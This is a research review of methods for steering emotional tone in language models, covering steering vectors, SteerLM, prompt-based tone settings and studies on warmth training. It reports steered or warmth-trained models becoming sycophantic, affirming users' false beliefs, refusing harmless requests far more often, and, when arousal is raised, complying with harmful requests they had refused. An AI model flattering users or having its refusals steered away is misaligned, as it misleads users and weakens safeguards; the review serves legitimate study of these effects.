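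Yong and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off but also suggest that tone and content are "approximately orthogonal" inside the model. Two directions are orthogonal if they meet at a right angle, so that moving along one changes nothing along the other. They base the suggestion on reading examples and report no measured angle. Their table is evidence against it, at least at α = 50. Even if the two directions were exactly orthogonal in the activations, the reply's content could still drift, because the model continues from the words it has already written and will go on to explain a betrayal once it has written that it feels betrayed.

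The test also makes tone and content hard to tell apart, because in an answer to "How do you feel?", the word "furious" is content as well as tone. The unsteered model already scored 69.54, which falls in the band that the scoring instructions describe as "strong and vivid" expression. A request for a refund would have been a harder and more useful test.

Stronger steering did not always raise the scores. Llama 3.1-8B scored 51.33 for disgust without steering, 61.60 at a strength of α = 5, 54.21 at α = 10 and 63.08 at α = 50. For a larger Qwen model, the trust score stayed at about 77 throughout.

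### A vector at the last layer is a bonus for certain words

Yong and colleagues add their vector only at the model's last layer, because the emotional state behind a text was easiest to read off there. Reading and writing are different matters, though. After the last layer, the network has nothing left to do except turn the activation h into a score for each word. Apart from a step that rescales the activation, the score of word i is

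Uᵢ · (h + α · v) = Uᵢ · h + α · (Uᵢ · v)

where Uᵢ is the word's output vector. The second term does not depend on the message or on the reply so far. Each word simply gets a fixed bonus or penalty, multiplied by α. Affect-LM's emotion term, β · Vᵢ · g(e), works the same way, so at the last layer a steering vector amounts to weighted decoding with a learned word list. This agrees with what Yong and colleagues see in their examples, where steering mainly favors words such as "exhausting" and "empty".

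A vector added at an earlier layer can do more, because the remaining layers process the shifted activation together with everything else, and attention can carry it to later words. The effect may therefore depend on context, which makes it harder to predict.

### A step that should remove the emotion

The published method for EmoVec includes a puzzling step. After computing the shift from the neutral to the emotional answer for every scenario, Yong and colleagues average the shifts for each emotion and subtract that average from each shift. They describe this as removing the influence of the particular scenarios. But ordinary steering would use the average shift from neutral to angry as its anger vector, so subtracting it leaves only how the angry scenarios differ from one another.

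The remaining steps can't restore it. They remove the directions in which these leftovers vary most across all emotions, then take the direction of greatest remaining variation within each emotion as its vector. That direction has no natural sign either, so the formula doesn't determine whether adding the anger vector makes the model angrier or calmer.

The results suggest that the program didn't follow the printed formulas. When Yong and colleagues plot the processed shifts, each emotion forms its own well-separated cluster. If they had subtracted each emotion's average, all the clusters would have the same center. Perhaps they instead subtracted the average over emotions for each scenario, which would fit their description better. The measured scores are unaffected, because they come from the vectors the program actually used. But we can't rely on the paper's explanation of why those vectors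 work, and anyone who follows the formulas may get quite different results.

### Choosing the strength for each situation

A fixed strength gives the same push to a question about fees and to a message about a bereavement. Yong and colleagues therefore add an adapter, a small two-layer network that reads the situation c and returns a strength λ(c). The steered activation is then

h + λ(c) · ‖h‖ · v

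where ‖h‖ is the length of the current activation and v has length 1. If the adapter returns 0.1, the push is always a tenth as long as the activation it acts on. This avoids one weakness of a fixed α, which may overwhelm a short activation and hardly affect a long one.

They tested it on 500 questions from a collection of Chinese counseling conversations, again with a language model as the judge. Qwen2.5-7B's score for emotional richness rose from 66.13 to 78.79, about level with unsteered Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model. Its scores for completeness (85.04 to 84.54) and professionalism (80.66 to 81.39) hardly changed. Llama 3.1-8B improved by a similar amount. This is a better result than the one at a fixed α of 50, because the answers gained about as much emotion with little apparent loss of substance, though the two tests used different questions and scores.

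The comparison with no steering doesn't yet show that the adapter chooses strengths well, because a well-chosen fixed strength might have done equally well. Every question came from someone seeking psychological help, so the adapter was never tested on a case where emotion would be out of place. Its training also did little to teach it to handle such cases, since the objective was to bring the steered activations close to those of emotional text. The adapter still needs to be tested on cases like that of the 2018 chatbot's customer who only wanted to know the overseas transaction fee, where the right strength would be near zero.

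Neither study compared steering with simply prompting for the emotion. The comparison would have been easy for EmoVec, which gets its vectors from answers the model wrote when prompted for the emotion. The argument for steering is that it adjusts emotion in finer steps, and the human ratings above are encouraging on this for disgust, fear and joy.

### Other models, other messages

Most studies of steering use one to three models, and a method that works on those may fail on others. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) checked this with up to 36 models from 14 families, but they did not test tone. Two of the methods they tested turn a handful of worked examples, such as countries paired with their capitals, into a vector. They checked whether adding this vector makes a model do the task without seeing the examples.

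In 35% of the combinations of model and task, one kind, the task vector, recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that the model reached with five examples. The other, the function vector, did so in 20% of combinations with the usual settings and in 52% after a long search for better ones. The best layer and strength varied widely, and Da Silva and colleagues found no feature of the models' design that explained the differences. Tone may be easier to steer, because many different words can make a sentence warmer, while a question about the capital of France has only one correct answer. Still, the finding is a good reason to test a λ of 0.15 on another model before relying on it there.

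A vector can also work on average but fail on particular messages. In experiments described in the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering moved a sizable share of inputs in the opposite direction to the one intended. Two different models had trouble with much the same behaviors, which suggests that the cause lies more in the behavior than in the model. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports the same pattern for seven ways of phrasing the prompts from which researchers compute a vector. All seven had a positive effect overall but often backfired. These studies concern behaviors other than tone, but the averages over 19 tasks in the table above could easily hide the same problem, which would matter to a company because each customer gets only one reply.

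Steering may also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) compares scores on general tests before and after steering. In its results for one behavior, Llama 2-7B scored 0.66 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, both without steering and with a vector based on the difference between two averages, the kind Diallo and colleagues used. With a vector based on the direction of greatest variation, it scored 0.49. Qwen2.5-7B lost at most 0.01 with any method. A small loss is only useful if the vector also produces the intended behavior, since a vector too weak to change anything would cause no loss at all.

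### Emotion vectors that change what a model agrees to do

A tone setting should affect how a model answers without affecting whether it answers. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* that emotion vectors affect both.

They replaced the list of 27 emotions with two scales from psychology, so an operator sets two numbers instead of 27. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to excited. Anger, for example, is unpleasant and excited, while relief is pleasant and calm. They first computed a vector for each of the 27 emotions in GoEmotions by subtracting the average activation for neutral comments from the average for that emotion. Then they asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words on both scales, and fitted one direction that best predicted the valence ratings and another, at a right angle to it, for arousal.

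The valence direction works largely as intended. On neutral prompts, pushing it fully up or down moved the text's valence by about three quarters of a point either way on a five-point scale, according to an automatic scorer. Arousal was harder to lower (−0.16) than to raise (+0.50). Pushing valence in either direction also raised arousal, since very pleasant and very unpleasant language both tend to be intense. This spill-over occurred even though the two directions are exactly orthogonal by construction, so making tone orthogonal to content may not keep them separate either.

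Then Sun and colleagues gave the steered models requests that a model might refuse. Lowering arousal raised the refusal rate from 20% to 86% and from 8% to 86% on two sets of questions used to catch needless refusals. Raising arousal reduced refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. It also made the models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Random directions of the same kind had no systematic effect. The effects appeared in three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

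These results are from the strongest settings, and a refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the other replies were dangerous or even coherent. But the change was gradual for arousal, so a moderate setting would have had a moderate effect.

Sun and colleagues trace emotion steering's effect on refusals to individual words. Refusals often use "sorry" and "can't", while compliant answers often use "sure" and "here". These groups of words lie in different regions of the valence and arousal scales, so steering the model toward one region makes the words there more likely. Once a reply has begun with "sorry", a refusal tends to follow. In the 2018 customer-care chatbot, "sorry" was a keyword for empathy and "sure" a keyword for passion. The choice between them affected little more than a reply's tone, because the chatbot could not carry out requests.

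## Warmth in present-day assistants: settings and training

Since December 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to choose how warm and how enthusiastic its replies sound. Both settings have the values More, Default and Less, which resemble the +1, 0 and −1 of the 2018 customer-care chatbot. But the settings are separate, so a user can ask for both warmth and enthusiasm, which a single number can't express. The middle values also differ in meaning, because the chatbot's 0 stood for a neutral tone, whereas Default is ChatGPT's usual tone. A user who wants neutral replies has to choose Less.

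OpenAI announced ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm settings on 19 December 2025, together with similar ones for emojis and for headers and lists. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) links the warmth and enthusiasm settings to complaints about tone. Many users had found GPT-5 less friendly than GPT-4o, which it replaced earlier that year, and by the time of the announcement some were complaining about the newer GPT-5.2.

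OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, a help page last updated around 1 December 2026, still lists the same settings and values. It illustrates them with a request for tips on preparing for a job interview. With more warmth, the sample answer begins "You've got this" and recommends a few strong stories, practicing out loud and showing curiosity about the team. With less warmth, it recommends researching the company, practicing answers, preparing examples and questions, and confirming the logistics.

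The warm sample therefore leaves out the company research and the logistics. The samples are illustrations, not a record of what ChatGPT does, but the content has again changed along with the tone. OpenAI asks for the usual length and completeness in the Less setting, but not in More.

OpenAI tells users that they keep "the same capabilities" whichever setting they choose, but it has not published how the settings work. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports that the settings probably extend custom instructions, the text in which users tell ChatGPT how to behave. If so, choosing More would add a sentence or two to what the model reads before it answers. No public information shows how those sentences are worded, whether OpenAI trains its models to follow them, how much warmer the replies become, or whether the replies stay as accurate.

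### SteerLM: a level written into the training text

A developer can also train a model to follow ratings written into its input. SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, attaches numeric ratings, including one for humor, to each training reply. People rate a sample of replies, and a second model learns to predict their ratings and labels a much larger collection. The main model then trains on messages, ratings and replies together. To get a funny answer, an operator writes a high humor rating into the input.

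*HelpSteer* (2023) applies the method to Llama 2. A 13-billion-parameter model predicts nine attributes, each rated from 0 to 4, and a 70-billion-parameter model writes the replies. *Steerable by Design* (2026), which uses a SteerLM-style model for comparison, gives the format as "Attributes: label:level", so a request for a very funny reply might include "humor:4".

This is conditional training, with the level written as ordinary text. With Niu and Bansal's scaled label, a politeness score of 0.8 produced an input twice as large as a score of 0.4, but here "2" and "4" are two tokens with separate embeddings. The model must have learned in earlier training that 3 lies between them, as a large language model presumably has.

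The method has a weakness that *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out. Training rewards the model for predicting the reply in the data, but nothing checks whether the replies it writes itself would get the requested rating. SteerLM 2.0 adds such a check. It starts from the rule that, for a message x, a reply y and requested attributes a,

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(y | x) · P(a | x, y)

The formula has the same form as the classifier-guided decoding that Shin and colleagues improved, with a rating model in place of the emotion classifier, but SteerLM 2.0 applies it during training. The SteerLM model generates several replies to each message, and further training moves its probabilities toward the product on the right side of the formula. The trained model therefore doesn't need a classifier during generation.

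*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its version of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and reached a very high perplexity. But that version changed the training procedure, so the result may not apply to the original SteerLM.

### Do models follow a number in the prompt?

The cheapest method is to put a number in the prompt and hope that the model understands it. *AI with Emotions* (2025) does this with valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how excited it is), both on a scale from −1 to 1. To find out whether a model follows such numbers, researchers can request several levels, measure the tone of each reply, and calculate

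slope = change in measured tone / change in requested tone

A slope of 1 means that the tone changes exactly as requested, and a slope of 0 means that the number has no effect.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, gave the small open model Qwen3-8B 100 writing requests with instructions such as "formality: 2/7". Another language model rated the results from 1 to 7. On average, the rating rose by 0.32 points for each one-point increase in the setting, so going from the lowest setting to the highest raised it by about two points. Exact control would have raised it by six.

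They built a slider that works on word probabilities instead. At each step, the program runs the model with and without a phrase such as "in a formal tone" and computes

log p(word) = log p(word, without the phrase) + λ · [log p(word, with the phrase) − log p(word, without the phrase)]

At λ = 1 this is the same as ordinary prompting, and higher values exaggerate whatever difference the phrase makes. The method is a form of weighted decoding in which the prompt supplies the word list. Its average slope of 0.61 was measured with λ spread from −10 to 10 over seven levels. The finished slider covers only 0 to 3, less than one step of the test scale, so that figure doesn't describe the slider people use. In a study with 12 people, those who had such controls matched 3.61 out of 4 requested properties of a text, compared with 3.31 for those who could only write prompts.

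Training on numeric targets doesn't guarantee a slope near 1 either. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, trained Llama 3.1-8B with targets for valence and arousal between −1 and 1. The untrained model wrote several replies for each target, an automatic scorer measured them, and training raised the probability of replies closer to the target relative to those further away. The slope of measured against requested values was only 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal. When asked for a valence of 1, the model reached about 0.19. The correlation between requested and measured valence was still 0.94, since correlation measures whether replies change in the right direction, not whether they change enough.

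Kim and Khalid trace the problem to the replies used for training. The most extreme replies to each prompt averaged a valence of only 0.22 in either direction, so there were no strongly emotional replies for training to favor. Spreading the targets evenly and sampling more replies, with more randomness, raised the slope for valence to 0.40 but hardly improved arousal. The scorer may account for part of the shortfall, since it was trained on mostly neutral texts and may seldom give extreme scores. No people rated the replies.

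Requesting a more intense emotion doesn't always make it stronger in the text. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) asked Llama 3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite 900 math and science problems in six emotions at intensities of 1/5, 3/5 and 5/5. In each model, a classifier detected the emotion more often at higher settings for only three of the six. Detection of joy fell from 39.7% to 34.4% of Llama's texts and from 76.0% to 69.0% of DeepSeek's. The classifier detects whether joy is present, not how strong it is, but a stronger request should at least not make joy harder to detect.

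Dokme and colleagues contrast this with rewriting models they trained themselves, in which a training weight sets the emotional strength. Human ratings stayed between 5.0 and 5.7 out of 10 for all weights up to 4 and rose only at 100 and 400, though Dokme and colleagues describe a steady rise from 5.6 to 8.1. At a weight of 100, a third of the rewritten problems had lost numbers or quantities from the original, and at 400 nearly all of them had.

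Feedback may not do much to help models hit a requested tone. *GenCtrl* (2026) used a program to prompt models for a story at a given level of formality, report the level they had reached, and prompt them again. Some still overshot badly after several rounds, and even a 14-billion-parameter model missed the target by about 0.25 on average. If the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the requests were spread evenly over it, a model that always wrote at 0.5, whatever the request, would also miss by 0.25 on average.

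Asking a model to change one property of a text can also change another. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) reports that when researchers asked Llama 3.3-70B to change a text's reading difficulty but not its formality, the formality also changed.

These results suggest that a menu with three values is sensible. The More and Less settings only have to produce a noticeable change in the right direction, and models do this better than they match exact levels.

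### Five models trained to be warmer

Most of the evaluations covered so far assessed whether a reply suited the message or, in customer care, whether it was helpful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, asked whether warmer replies are still true. The Oxford Internet Institute study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reported nearly the same main results.

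Ibrahim and colleagues used five models: Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama 3.1-70B and GPT-4o. They selected 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. The selection was balanced across types of request such as factual questions, creative writing and advice. They told GPT-4o to make each reply warmer while keeping its exact meaning and accuracy, and checked 50 of the rewritten replies by hand. They then fine-tuned the five models on the rewritten replies, training the finished models a little further.

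To measure warmth, they used a score called SocioT, which relies on GPT-2. In simplified form,

warmth = log P(text | "My friend said") − log P(text | "The stranger said")

A text scores high if GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability when it is attributed to a friend than to a stranger. The full score also uses other pairs, such as mentors and examiners. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then leveled off, so the researchers tested the models after the second pass.

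A later study of empathy gives reason to doubt SocioT, which matched people's judgments of which of two replies was more empathetic in only 31% of cases, when chance would give 50%. But empathy and warmth aren't the same, and Ibrahim and colleagues also had people rate the replies. These raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

The models then answered questions from four tests in their own words, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows how much the error rate rose on average after warmth training.

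| Test | What it covers | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | general facts | 4.9 |

Errors rose in all five models. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusted for the model and the test. This is a large change, since the original models made errors on only 4% to 35% of questions. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, but that range must refer to particular models or conditions, because all four averages are below 9.

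### Sad users and false beliefs

Ibrahim and colleagues also added a personal remark to each question. When the user sounded sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.24 points.

Emotional language can lower accuracy even without warmth training. Dokme and colleagues found that 18 models were 2 to 10 percentage points less accurate when problems were written in emotional language, even though all the numbers in the problems stayed the same. Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison largely controls for this effect, because the original models received the same sad remarks.

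In another condition, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. In the paper's example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

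Ibrahim and colleagues call this sycophancy, meaning affirming what a user believes whether or not it is correct. The false belief accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points, because the warm models' error rate was already about 7 points higher without one.

Their definition of warmth may contribute, because it included "validating language" as well as empathy, informal wording and words like "we". A model that learns to validate people's feelings may easily go on to validate their claims. Training on warm replies that contradict the user would separate the two. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest something similar, such as learning from the way skilled therapists disagree.

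### Warmth or fine-tuning?

Further training can damage a model regardless of what the data contains, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on the knowledge test MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of math problems, except that Llama 3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length lowered the average rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

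In the most important check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, Llama 3.1-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of comparisons. If fine-tuning alone had caused the warm models' extra errors, the cold models should have become less accurate too. The evidence is a little weaker for GPT-4o, because the researchers trained its cold version at a lower learning rate to keep it stable, and a lower rate also does less damage to accuracy.

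Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, objected that the study lacked a simpler control, a model fine-tuned on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. They collected a larger set of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on the original replies or on warm versions. The accuracy figures below average their results on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA. The empathy scores come from a test of mental health questions, and higher is better.

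| | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before training | 66.3% | 67.3% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy, unchanged replies | 62.0% | 61.7% | 54.3% |
| Accuracy, warm replies | 60.3% | 61.0% | 58.0% |
| Empathy, before training | 3.47 | 3.95 | 3.55 |
| Empathy, unchanged replies | 3.25 | 3.04 | 3.19 |
| Empathy, warm replies | 4.28 | 4.00 | 4.49 |

On average, accuracy fell by 6.3 points after training on unchanged replies and by 5.9 points after training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the drop is caused by the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions, not by the warmth.

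This finding and the cold models' results could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of only their larger models, and the one small Llama in their study was also the one that lost general knowledge. Fine-tuning may harm small models more than large ones, especially when it uses ten times as many conversations. In that case, the warm Llama 3.1-8B is poor evidence against warmth, but the results for Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1-70B remain valid.

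The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which leave little room for tact. Ibrahim and colleagues had the models reply freely, but they found little change on MMLU, which is also multiple-choice. Warmth may therefore reduce accuracy mainly in open conversation, which is how people use an assistant.

The reply provides little evidence about sycophancy. In Shi and colleagues' test, the models resisted the user's view in only about 4% to 6% of cases before any training. That left almost no room for sycophancy to increase, so the test can't show whether warmth increases it.

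### Attempts to keep the warmth and lose the errors

Shi and colleagues also tried to train warmth without the loss. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples from the same kinds of task as their tests. In one version, every reply was warm. In an "adaptive" version, the tone depended on the task: direct for math, logic and law, firm where a user might want agreement, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

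Accuracy held up much better with this data. After training on the all-warm version, Llama 3.1-8B scored the same as before on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA. But it hardly became warmer. Its empathy score rose by 0.14, compared with 0.81 after training on the warm ShareGPT replies, and Qwen3-8B's empathy score fell. Practice on similar questions may also have helped accuracy, but we can't tell how much without a neutral version of the data.

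This experiment also gives some evidence against warmth. MASK, the test from which Ibrahim and colleagues took their conspiracy questions, checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise presents as true. After all-warm training, honesty on this test fell from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen3 and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. With the adaptive tones, the scores were 42% for Llama, 51% for Qwen3 and 62% for DeepSeek. The two versions used the same questions, so the difference comes from the replies, and it favors the adaptive tones in all three models. The paper's title therefore presents warmth too favorably.

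When Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make Qwen2.5-7B more empathetic by rewarding empathy directly, the model became worse at recalling facts and less honest on the MASK benchmark. They ran this experiment only once, on one model.

### If only the instructions change

If ChatGPT's settings work by adding instructions, the experiments with trained models are only indirect evidence about them. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested instructions, giving the original Llama 3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o a system prompt (instructions the model reads before the conversation) with the same request for warmth that had guided the rewriting. Accuracy fell again, but by less and not as consistently across models and tests. It fell most when users stated a false belief, by up to 14 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 12 for Llama 3.1-70B.

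Shi and colleagues used the same warmth prompt and got mixed results. GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. Some of this drop may be an artifact, because the test checks the wording of the reply against a reference answer, and a chatty reply may not match. Llama 3.1-8B's score on a test of medical reasoning halved from 43.4% to 21.7%, but its math score rose from 39.0% to 64.6%. The comparison prompt included an instruction to answer directly, which may have lowered the earlier math score by keeping the model from working through the problems. GPT-4o-mini scored highest on TriviaQA with a prompt that called for warmth only in response to emotional content.

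Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models mostly kept their scores on standard capability tests but told people more falsehoods, so OpenAI's statement that capabilities stay the same does not rule out a loss of accuracy. A model can answer correctly on a test that the Earth is round and still endorse a user's claim that it is flat. OpenAI has had this problem before, and in 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because the model had become too sycophantic.

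The models in these two studies are all now old or small. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight current models, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but reversed the approach by asking for accuracy and measuring the effect on warmth. A simulated user put pressure on the model over five messages, for example by asking it to say, without any evidence, that a colleague had missed a deadline deliberately. Another language model then judged whether the tested model had given in and whether it had acknowledged what the user was going through.

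With an ordinary prompt, the models gave in to the user or flattered them in 26% to 64% of conversations, but all except Grok 4.6 were seldom cold. A prompt that put accuracy first reversed this. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while its rate of coldness (ignoring or misrepresenting the user's feelings, or overriding their choices) rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. For GPT-6-Astra, sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 3.1% and coldness rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. So in current models, an instruction about one of these traits still affects the other.

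A third prompt kept the rules about evidence and pressure but also told the model to show warmth in proportion to what the user had shared. In the four models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested with it, sycophancy fell by about half or more, to 24.9% for Gemini and 8.2% for GPT-6-Astra, and the models were no colder than before. Sycophancy was still 5 to 18 points higher than with the accuracy prompt. The researchers had tuned the third prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.
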